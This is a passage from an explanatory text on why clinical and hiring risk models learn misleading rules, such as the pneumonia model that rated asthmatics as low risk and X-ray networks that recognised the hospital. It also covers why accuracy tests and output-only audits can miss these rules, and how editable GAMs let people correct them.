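Past decisions can also distort medical records. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that a doctor's judgement, the social context and a shortage of resources can all influence which diagnosis is recorded. A difference in diagnosis rates between two populations may therefore reflect how they were diagnosed rather than a difference in their health.

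The effect of past errors on a model depends on whether they are random or shared. If ten managers disagree at random, a model fitted to their decisions roughly averages their opinions and may be more consistent than any of them. But if all ten underrate the same kind of applicant, the model will underrate those applicants too.

Judgements have one advantage over outcomes in that institutions usually record them for everybody. Staff at a child-maltreatment hotline, for example, decide whether to follow up each report, but the hotline learns outcomes only for the reports they follow up. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this situation. Hiding the outcomes of cases that staff did not follow up made every method that relied on outcomes less accurate, but did not affect a model trained on the human decisions. A method that combined decisions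 and outcomes did best, except in its known failure case. Training on human decisions is risky because a mistake that all the staff make looks the same in the data as shared expertise.

### Informative gaps

A missing value can reveal a decision not to take a measurement. Cooper and colleagues noted that the pneumonia database coded both missing and normal values as zero for most features, not just asthma.

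In the records, 91% of the patients had a heart rate of zero. Caruana's team noticed this two decades later, when their model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape. It showed high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates, but nothing informative between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the data had no values in that range.

The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test whose result can rise with kidney damage or heart failure. The team concluded that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. This is plausible, but patients with normal results also received a zero, which could explain the lower risk instead.

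If the team was right, the model had partly learned doctors' habits. Such a model can predict well until the habits change. Suppose a hospital closes its laboratory at night. A severely ill patient who arrives at 2 a.m. will have a zero for the test, and the model will lower her predicted risk.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke, apparently because they identified people who used a lot of health care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor would have none of these entries in her records, whatever her real risk.

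Lasko and colleagues argued against treating all such patterns as cheating. A sufficiently powerful model can learn what it means when a test is done at a weekend or ordered by a particular doctor. Radiologists use similar information when they ask who ordered a scan and why. But ordering habits differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model that depends on them may fail at another hospital or in later years.

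### Feedback from the tool's own decisions

Once a tool is in use, its decisions help create its next training records. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this cycle for decisions such as loans and admissions. An institution publishes a model, accepts people who score above a threshold, and sees outcomes only for them. If it retrains on those outcomes alone, each model determines which cases the next one can learn from.

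This makes some mistakes last much longer than others. If the college's model underestimates the dropout risk of applicants from one town, some of them will enrol and drop out, and retraining will correct the estimate. If the model overestimates their risk and the college rejects them all, there will be no new records to correct the estimate.

Feedback can also occur when predictions determine who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a treatment helps patients with fast-growing tumours but not those with slow-growing ones. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse, so the hospital gives the treatment only to patients with slow-growing tumours.

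Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone is treated, 60 patients in the fast-growing group die and 30 in the slow-growing group. After the hospital adopts the model, it stops treating the fast-growing group, and 80 of them die, while deaths in the other group stay at 30. Twenty more people have died, but the model's AUC has risen from 0.65 to 0.75 (counting ties as half), because the patients it ranked as high-risk now die more often. Retraining on the new records would only strengthen the prediction that led the hospital to withhold treatment.

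### Why deleting a sensitive feature often fails

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs may not prevent discrimination if the bias is in the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict, as it was with the health tool. Neither the original tool nor the three models that Obermeyer's team trained used race, yet the share of Black patients in the top 3% ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% depending on the label.

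A further reason is that other features can jointly reveal the deleted one. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women, and the firm removes sex from its records but keeps three other features:

| Feature | Women who have it | Men who have it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Past part-time work | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Degree in a mostly female subject | 45% | 15% | 3 |

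None of these features reliably identifies women on its own. But if they are independent within each sex, the odds that an applicant with all three is a woman are 3 × 2 × 3, or 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. In reality such features overlap, which usually weakens the combined evidence, but a full CV contains many more than three.

Suppose managers shortlisted 50% of the men and 30% of equally able women. A flexible model trained on those decisions, but not given the applicants' sex, would predict a 31% chance of shortlisting for applicants with all three features and 45% for applicants with none. It would reproduce much of the managers' bias and penalise the few men who share those features.

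The firm could also delete the three features, but they may carry information about ability that it wants to keep. The pneumonia team faced the same difficulty with asthma and wheezing. Deletion can still help when a developer chooses the features by how they relate to the true outcome. The simpler model that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested left out past spending as well as race.

### What more records would fix

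More records of the same kind reduce random error but not bias. With 400 admitted students and a dropout rate of 10%, the standard error of the college's estimate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. With 40,000 students it would be 0.15 points. The estimate would still be about 12 points below the rate among all applicants, but the smaller standard error would make the college more confident in it.

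Schubert and colleagues made the same point with a simulation in which they calculated the tested patients' risks exactly, as if they had unlimited data. When testing was highly selective and most cases were invisible on the ECG, the scores had an AUC of 0.38 among untested patients, which is worse than chance. Reweighting the tested patients using their ECGs did not prevent this reversal. Reweighting them using their true chance of being tested did, but calculating that chance required information the model didn't have.

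| Distortion | Effect of more records of the same kind | What could help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment changes the outcome | More precise risk under usual care | Outcomes under different care |
| Selective labels | More precise risk among people let through | Outcomes for some people who would normally be rejected |
| Proxy label | Better prediction of the proxy | A label closer to the real goal |
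| Past judgements as labels | Random disagreement averages out, shared bias remains | Outcomes that don't depend on the same judges |
| Informative gaps | More precise picture of current testing habits | Separate codes for "normal" and "not measured" |
| Feedback | Can entrench the error | Some decisions made without the tool |

Even a small amount of the right data can be useful. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reported that its method could identify the least biased of Obermeyer's three labels from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The college could admit 30 of the 600 rejected applicants at random. About nine of them would drop out, which would be very unlikely if the true dropout rate among rejected applicants were 10%. The experiment would use 30 places and leave about nine students with an unfinished degree. A hospital can rarely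 run such an experiment ethically.

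## Why accuracy tests and output checks can miss a wrong rule

Developers usually test a model's accuracy on records they held back from training, and outside auditors often submit cases and study the scores. A model with the asthma rule could pass both checks, and it would score higher on the accuracy test than a corrected version.

### Correcting the rule makes the measured accuracy worse

The *Brier score* is a common measure of accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a death counts as 1 and a survival as 0, so lower is better. In the invented hospital, 50 of the 1,000 asthmatics died in hospital, but 250 would have died at home. If a model predicts 5% for every asthmatic, its Brier score for the group is:

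(50 × 0.95² + 950 × 0.05²) / 1,000 = 0.0475

Suppose a doctor raises the prediction to 25%, the true risk at home. The test records still contain only 50 deaths, so the score becomes:

(50 × 0.75² + 950 × 0.25²) / 1,000 = 0.0875

The safer prediction nearly doubles the measured error. This would happen with other numbers too. If a share q of a group died in the test records, and the model predicts p for everyone in the group, then:

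Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model's predictions don't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A model therefore gets the best possible score by predicting the recorded death rate, regardless of the care that produced that rate.

The AUC also moves in the wrong direction. The table compares the two versions of the model, both of which predict 11% for patients without asthma:

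| Measure | Outcome used for the test | Model predicts 5% for asthmatics | Model predicts 25% for asthmatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, asthmatics only | Deaths in hospital | 0.0475 | 0.0875 |
| Brier score, asthmatics only | Deaths if sent home | 0.2275 | 0.1875 |
| AUC, all patients | Deaths in hospital | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| AUC, all patients | Deaths if sent home | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The hospital can calculate only the rows for deaths in hospital, where the corrected model has an AUC worse than guessing.

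Across all 10,000 patients, the correction raises the Brier score only from 0.093 to 0.097, because asthmatics are a tenth of the patients. A developer comparing dozens of versions might discard the corrected one without learning that the difference involved asthma. Checking the asthmatics separately would not help, since the original prediction for them matches the records. When Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the real pneumonia records, the model with the highest AUC contained the asthma rule.

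A test set can also share misleading patterns with the training data because of how the data was put together. Lasko and colleagues described a dataset whose developers collect mostly sick patients from one source and mostly healthy patients from another, then number them in order. A model can learn to associate low patient numbers with disease. In a second example, the records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, stop when the sepsis begins, while other patients' records run until they leave hospital, so a model can use the length of a record to identify sepsis. In both cases the test records contain the same clue as the training records, so the model does well on the test but badly on new patients.

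### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-documented examples of such clues come from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia work at hospitals that did not supply their training images (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

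A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. One reason for the drop is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so knowing which hospital an image came from helped predict its label. Zech's team calculated that a model could reach an AUC of 0.861 by ranking patients by hospital alone.

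A second network, trained only to identify the hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital could not help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

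The team then ran an experiment to isolate the effect. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients always had pneumonia overall. Only the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
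| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on the internal test and worse in Indiana. A developer who chose among these five networks by internal accuracy would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. In the unadjusted data, two of the five comparisons between internal and external tests showed no significant drop. The network trained on both hospitals also did at least as well in Indiana as the networks trained on only one. For that network, the study is stronger evidence that the 0.931 figure was misleading than that pooling the data did any harm.

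In 2020, many developers of COVID-19 detectors created a more extreme version of the problem by taking all their images of infected patients from one collection and all their other images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks on data assembled the same way to see what they would learn. One dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 NIH images of patients without the disease.

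In the 2020 preprint of the study, the networks trained on this dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-back images and 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Valencia images, expecting fewer misleading clues because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. These networks did no better on outside images, with an AUC of 0.995 on held-back Valencia images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, had a similar gap.

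The team also swapped the left/right markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. For the uninfected patient, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. For the infected patient, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the network also used other information in the image.

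These networks probably did little harm to patients. The Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, reported that at least one faulty model had reached several hospitals, but that it was unclear whether anyone used it for diagnosis. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Later work supported the main finding and tried some remedies. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) compared 655 COVID-19 images with 1,069 images of other pneumonias and reported observations similar to DeGrave's. The images of other pneumonias all predated COVID-19, so a network could again have separated the groups by when hospitals took the X-rays. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found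 that a network trained with one label per X-ray was prone to such shortcuts. More detailed annotations reduced the shortcuts and improved diagnosis, especially on external data.

A model can score lower on a second dataset even if it did not use a shortcut. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* tested four networks on a public dataset from Guangzhou and on one from a Hainan hospital with stricter diagnoses. The average F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan data. The stricter labels may have been harder to predict.

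### Equally accurate models that disagree

In the asthma and X-ray examples, the wrong rule improved the test score. In other cases, several rules do equally well on the test, and the training software ends up with one of them more or less by accident. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models with about the same accuracy on held-back records.

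Suppose every patient with asthma in a hospital's records owns an inhaler, and no other patient does. One model learns a weight of −0.85 for asthma and zero for the inhaler, and another learns the reverse. The models make identical predictions for every patient in the records, so no test on those records can distinguish them. But for a new patient who has asthma and no inhaler, the first model predicts a 5% risk of death and the second predicts 11%.

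D'Amour's team showed that this can happen even when the model has exactly the right form. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of:

β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, so no one can tell from those counts which is right. But the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

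The same problem appeared in a real genetic model. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so researchers often group them and use one variant from each group. D'Amour's team built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they used. All were about equally accurate on British test data, but their accuracy varied much more among people the study classed as "non-British". The correlation between the models' accuracy rankings on the two sets of data was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

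Changing only the random numbers that start a neural network's training can produce models that are almost equally accurate but behave differently. The team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in these numbers, and all were right about 75.9% of the time, with a typical variation of about 0.1 percentage points. In image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and predictions from health records, they found that such near-identical models could perform differently on *stress tests*, which target a specific behaviour the model needs. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) notes that equally accurate models can also yield different explanations of their predictions.

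A developer can look for underspecification by training a model several times and checking where the predictions differ. This test would not have revealed the asthma rule. D'Amour and colleagues cited the pneumonia work as an example of a different, structural problem, in which the model that best fits the records must include the misleading pattern. If the pneumonia team had trained 50 networks, all 50 would probably have linked asthma to low risk, and the matching results would have falsely reassured the team.

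Only some of the stress tests could have caught the asthma rule. Comparing accuracy between groups of patients would have missed it, because the predictions for asthmatics were accurate. Testing on data from another hospital would have missed it if that hospital also sent asthmatics to intensive care. Changing one patient's details and checking how the prediction changed could have caught it.

### Changing an input and watching the score

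An *output-only audit* uses this last method, among others, and does not require access to the model's rules, code or training records. An auditor submits an invented patient, notes the predicted risk, adds a history of asthma and resubmits the patient. In the invented hospital's model, the risk falls from 11% to 5%, and a doctor would immediately ask why. The pneumonia team could have done this with their neural network in minutes in the 1990s, but only if somebody had thought to test asthma.

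For some models, an auditor can use a short list of such tests to reconstruct the formula, even if the vendor keeps it secret. If a logistic regression has 46 yes-or-no features and reports its probabilities, the auditor needs only 47 invented patients, one with every feature set to "no" and 46 who each have a different single feature set to "yes". The differences in log-odds between the first patient and each of the others are the model's weights.

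A neural network may combine features in ways that single changes miss. Suppose asthma lowers the predicted risk only for patients who arrived through the emergency room. If the auditor's invented patient came from a nursing home, adding asthma would change nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. Finding the rule would require changing both features together. The number of combinations grows quickly:

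| Yes-or-no features changed together | Possible changes among 46 features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 1,035 |
| 3 | 15,180 |

The tests could also start from any of about 70 trillion possible patients. A computer can run 15,180 tests almost instantly, but it can't identify which results are medically absurd. A doctor who spent one minute on each triple would need 253 hours, or more than six working weeks. Real features such as age and blood pressure have many possible values, which makes the list of tests longer, and there is no fixed list for a language model that reads CVs.

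An auditor cannot test for some dangerous patterns by changing an input, because the model has no input for the condition involved. Pregnancy, Caruana's hypothetical example of a hidden danger, is not among the 46 pneumonia features. A network could still have predicted a low risk for pregnant women if some combination of age, sex and test results tended to identify them. If asthma had been deleted from the inputs, an auditor could not have switched it on and off to test its effect either.

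Changing an input can also create a patient who could not exist, such as one with no other diseases and severe kidney failure. The training records contain nobody like this, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary, and the auditor may learn little from it about real patients. Even with realistic cases, the auditor has to recognise that a result is wrong, which would be hard in the earlier heart failure example.

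*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument more generally. Output-only tests can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but without further assumptions, no finite number of tests can prove that none exist. The results also depend on which cases the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the test cases in advance can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.

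*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more credit to this kind of audit and argues that auditors should always at least be able to query the system. Queries provide evidence of how the system actually behaves, while documents describe what its developer intended. Auditors can repeat queries easily, use the same method on any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since the second also leaves open when auditors need more than queries. Switching each feature of a scoring tool on and off takes so little effort that auditors have hardly any excuse for omitting it, but a clean result should not count for much.

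### Other hospitals, other treatments and trials

The usual next step is to test the model on data from another hospital. This can reveal that it relies on clues specific to one hospital, such as the left/right markers. But Lasko and colleagues noted that developers often respond to a bad result by adding the new hospital's data to the training set. Accuracy then recovers at that hospital but may again be close to guessing at a third.

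A good result on data from elsewhere can also mislead. DeGrave's team found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays almost as well in the other dataset as in their own. If more men than women in both places had COVID-19, a network could use sex as a clue and pass the external test without detecting the disease. Zech's team described how a network may learn to diagnose a collapsed lung by looking for the chest tube that doctors often insert to treat it. The network would do well at any hospital that uses chest tubes, but fail to diagnose new patients who don't have one yet. The same problem arises with asthma, because most hospitals would presumably give extra care to an asthmatic with pneumonia.

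Measured performance also depends on the makeup of the test set. Lasko's team pointed out that performance can rise at a new site simply because more of its patients have an easily recognised form of the disease, and a dishonest developer could exploit this when choosing a test set.

A more direct test would use outcomes under the alternative decision, which for the pneumonia model is treatment at home. On those outcomes, the version that predicted 25% for asthmatics would have a better Brier score than the other version, 0.1875 compared with 0.2275. However, real records of home treatment would have selective labels, because doctors would probably have sent home only the mildest asthmatics.

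A randomised trial can avoid this problem by comparing what happens to patients when doctors use the model and when they don't. It counts deaths instead of prediction errors, so reproducing the old records doesn't improve the model's result. But a trial of ordinary size can miss a rule that affects few people. Suppose the doctors in one group admit everyone, and those in the other use the model and send home all the asthmatics. In the invented hospital, sending them home would raise the overall death rate from 10.4% to 12.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 4,000 patients in each group.

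If asthma were a tenth as common, the death rate would rise only from 10.9% to 11.1%, and the researchers would need about 385,000 patients in each group of a trial. They would need far fewer if they examined asthmatics separately, but they could do that only if they already suspected asthma. Patients would also have to die during the trial to provide the evidence, so it makes sense to look for absurd rules before running one.

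### What an auditor needs to see

Casper and colleagues distinguished four main kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to the pneumonia network:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal about the pneumonia network |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Adding asthma lowers the predicted risk |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well | Which parts of the network respond to asthma |
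| White-box | All the weights, and the ability to retrain the model | How asthma combines with other features, after much more work |
| Outside-the-box | Training records, code, documents and internal test results | The records cover only hospital patients and omit treatment |

White-box access generally allows much stronger tests than queries alone. An auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which small change to an input would alter the output most, and can study whether a network's internal values encode a sensitive characteristic. Casper's team acknowledged that methods for interpreting these values are imperfect. Much of their evidence also comes from image classifiers and language models, where auditors are often looking for harmful abilities or inputs that break the safeguards.

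An auditor of a risk score may learn more from the training records and documents than from the weights. An auditor who learned that the pneumonia network predicted death in hospital, and that its users wanted to decide whom to treat at home, could see the mismatch without testing the network. The auditor would then have reason to ask about asthma, heart failure and any other condition that prompts extra care. It also helped the auditors of the health-spending tool to know that its label was cost. Documents can be incomplete or wrong, though, so an auditor should still query the model.

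While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper's team called this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code alone, since the code that trained the pneumonia network would not have contained the rule that asthma lowered the risk. But this is a reason to give auditors the weights and training records as well, not to limit them to queries.

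Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Casper's team proposed letting auditors run their tests through an interface that never releases the model's weights, or at a secure site at the company. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. A vendor could also disclose many of the most useful facts about a scoring tool, such as which outcome it predicts, which people the records cover and which decisions affected their outcomes, without giving a competitor the means to copy the model.

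## Models whose rules can be read and edited

An auditor can find the asthma rule in a neural network only by thinking to test for asthma, but in some other types of model they can read the rule directly. Caruana's team used one of these types, the *generalized additive model* (GAM), when they returned to the pneumonia records in 2015. A GAM gives each feature its own curve, so a doctor can check the curves one at a time and redraw any that look dangerous.

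### One curve for each feature

A GAM adds up one contribution per feature, as logistic regression does:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here β₀ is a baseline, x₁ is the patient's value for the first feature, and f₁ is a curve that turns this value into a risk score. In logistic regression, every curve must be a straight line. A GAM's curves can have any shape, which matters for a feature such as body temperature, because very low and very high values are both dangerous. If the outcome is a quantity such as a cost, developers use a different scale instead of log-odds.

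The software shifts each curve so that its average over the training records is zero. A positive score therefore means a higher risk than average. In the pneumonia model, the baseline log-odds are about −2.2, a risk of 10%. Age contributes −0.27 for a 40-year-old and +0.35 for an 86-year-old, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If an 86-year-old with such a fever is otherwise average, her log-odds are −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the risk is 19%.

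The fever adds the same amount to the log-odds at any age. A *GA2M* drops this restriction for selected pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term is a grid of scores that the software can draw as a heat map. One pair in the pneumonia model was age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, so no single age curve could fit both groups. Pair terms make the model more accurate but harder to read. *BAM* (2026) notes that each pair term can have a complicated shape and proposes restricting every pair to an ellipse.

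### How the software draws the curves

Statisticians traditionally fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined segments. Caruana's team used boosted trees instead. Microsoft researchers later released a faster version of the method, the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), as part of a free software package that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, described. It works roughly like this:

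1. Start with the baseline, so that every patient has the same predicted risk.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the current errors, using only age. The tree might split the patients at 67.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve, then do the same for each of the other features in turn.
4. Repeat the cycle, up to thousands of times, until predictions for held-back records stop improving.
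5. Freeze the curves, rank the pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining errors, and fit the best pairs in the same way.

In an ordinary boosted-tree ensemble, one tree can split on age and then on blood pressure, so nobody can separate the two effects. In this method, each tree in the first four steps uses only one feature, so the software can add all the age trees together and store the result as a table with a score for each age.

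Because each step is small, the order of the features hardly matters, and training tends to spread an effect across correlated features instead of assigning all of it to the first one. Training is somewhat slower than for similar opaque models, but predictions are very fast, since the software only looks up scores and adds them.

To get error bars, the software trains repeatedly on random samples of the records and averages the resulting curves, a technique called *bagging*. Caruana's team used 100 rounds of training and plotted one standard deviation around each curve. Of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, they kept 10, a number they chose by checking accuracy on held-back data. The final model had 56 terms.

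*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a faster method called GAMformer, a pretrained model that estimates all the curves for a new dataset in one pass.

### What the pneumonia curves revealed

On the test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857 and the GAM without pairs had 0.854. Random forests, which average many decision trees, scored 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843. The differences are small. The comparison did not include neural networks, which Caruana and colleagues said had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records. The GA2M beat logistic regression by 0.014, so it may have been slightly less accurate than the network that the team rejected in the 1990s.

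Part of the GA2M's advantage came from fitting its own curves to continuous features. For the 1990s project, doctors had divided each of these features into ranges, such as ages 18 to 39 and 40 to 54. When Caruana's team trained a GA2M on these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC was about 0.01 lower.

Besides the lower risk for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain, the curves revealed something odd about age. Risk was low and flat up to 50, climbed quickly from 66 to 90 and then levelled off, but it also had three sudden changes:

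| Age | Change in risk | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | Small jump | Retirement may have changed patients' insurance, activity or willingness to seek care early |
| 86 | Jump | Doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact |
| Over 100 | Fall | The records contained very few such patients, so the model may have fitted noise |

The team could not tell from the curve which explanations were right. The error bars helped a little, since they were fairly narrow around 67 and much wider above 90.

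Opaque models trained on these records can contain the same odd patterns. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reported that a random forest and a boosted-tree model also predicted a lower risk after 100, but that the pattern was harder to detect in those models. This supports the pneumonia team's worry that their network had learned dangerous rules they could not see.

A strange curve isn't always wrong, however. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the unedited model would be good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under usual care, which is what the records show.

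### Editing the curves

GAM Changer is a free tool for editing a GAM in a web browser. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) used it on the pneumonia model during a video call. A machine-learning researcher made the changes after a discussion with a doctor and two other researchers.

They began with the age curve. The researcher selected the part above 100 and set it level with the score for slightly younger patients. The tool immediately recalculated the model's accuracy on a sample of 5,000 training records. The edit affected 28 patients and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer. The group then replaced the jump at 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, so patients just under 86 would not miss care.

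The researcher clicked "delete" for asthma, which changed the score for asthmatics from about −0.2 to 0. The tool saves each edit with a time and a comment, and lets users reverse it.

Some edits depend on which mistakes users would rather accept. In a second model, for sepsis in children, a doctor raised the risk score for abnormally low blood pressure, even though many of the lowest readings were probably measurement errors. The doctor preferred extra false alarms to missed cases. Wang's team pointed out that a model for prostate cancer screening might need edits that reduce false alarms instead, even if it then missed more cases.

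Seven data scientists also tried the tool on a loan model and disagreed about its curve for debt. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five flattened the curve anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another kept the overall trend and only smoothed small bumps, and a fourth would have wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that anyone could add any relationship they wanted to the model. Wang's team acknowledged that their safeguards could not prevent harmful or malicious edits.

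### Whether the asthma edit works

It matters when the developer removes the asthma effect. Caruana's advice is to keep suspect features during training and delete their terms afterwards. In the invented hospital, 5% of the 1,000 asthmatics died and 11% of the 9,000 other patients. Suppose 80% of the asthmatics wheeze, compared with 10% of the others, and that wheezing makes no difference to the risk within either group. A logistic regression would then give these predictions:

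| What the developer does | Asthmatic who wheezes | Asthmatic who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | 5% | 5% |
| Drops asthma before training | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| Trains with asthma, then deletes its term | 11% | 11% |
| True risk at home | 25% | 25% |

A model trained without the asthma feature uses wheezing as a substitute and gives it a weight of −0.31. When asthma is included in training, its own term captures the whole effect, so the developer can remove the effect by deleting that term.

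Real features may be correlated, so deleting one term may not remove the whole effect. In the earlier example, where asthmatics all owned inhalers and nobody else did, an EBM trained in small alternating steps would divide the asthma effect of −0.85 about equally between the two features. Deleting the asthma term would leave about −0.43 in the inhaler term, so the model would still predict a risk of only 7.4% for asthmatics. The editor would have to find and delete the inhaler term too. In the real records, wheezing and chronic lung disease might carry part of the asthma effect in the same way.

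Even cleanly deleting the asthma score leaves the prediction at 11%, less than half the true risk at home. A score of zero implies that asthmatics are like average patients, which hardly any doctor would believe. Wang's team called the edit conservative and wrote that "further experiments are needed" to see whether the score should be higher. GAM Changer's accuracy display can't be used to check this because it relies on the same hospital deaths. The team treated accuracy on old records as secondary and planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

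Weld suggested instead adding a feature for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, then retraining the model. The new feature might account for the benefit of the extra care, leaving asthma with a positive weight. That weight would be estimated from data rather than guessed, but only if the hospital had recorded the right kind of care and some asthmatics had gone without it. In the invented hospital, every asthmatic went to intensive care, so adding a feature could not help estimate how they would have done elsewhere.

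### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants organisations to use readable models for all high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to the common alternative of keeping an opaque model and using a second model to explain it, because the explanation will sometimes be wrong about what the first model does.

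She also gave practical reasons. A judge may know something important that a risk tool leaves out. A judge who can read the tool's rules can see what is missing and adjust for it, but can't tell how large an adjustment to make if the score is opaque. Long questionnaires also cause errors. If a tool needs 130 answers and staff mistype 1% of them, 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

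*Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposed rule that organisations should not use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. Opaque models would rarely, if ever, qualify. The rule would be hard to apply in practice, because failing to find an accurate readable model doesn't prove that none exists.

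Rudin prefers models much shorter than a GA2M, such as the *rule list*, a series of if-then statements that a person applies in order until one fits. She cited a list of three rules that used only age and the number of past crimes, and predicted reoffending about as well as a widely used commercial tool. Such lists are easy to apply and to contest. They also show how features work together, whereas a GAM shows each feature's effect separately.

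Points scores are closely related to GAMs. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains that developers usually divide each continuous feature into ranges, which turns its curve into steps. Rescaling and rounding these steps gives whole-number points, as on the loan scorecard. At 20 points per doubling of the odds, the pneumonia model's age scores of −0.27 and +0.35 become −8 and +10, and the asthma score of −0.2 becomes −6. A doctor looking at the card would immediately see that asthma takes points off.

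### How much accuracy readable models cost

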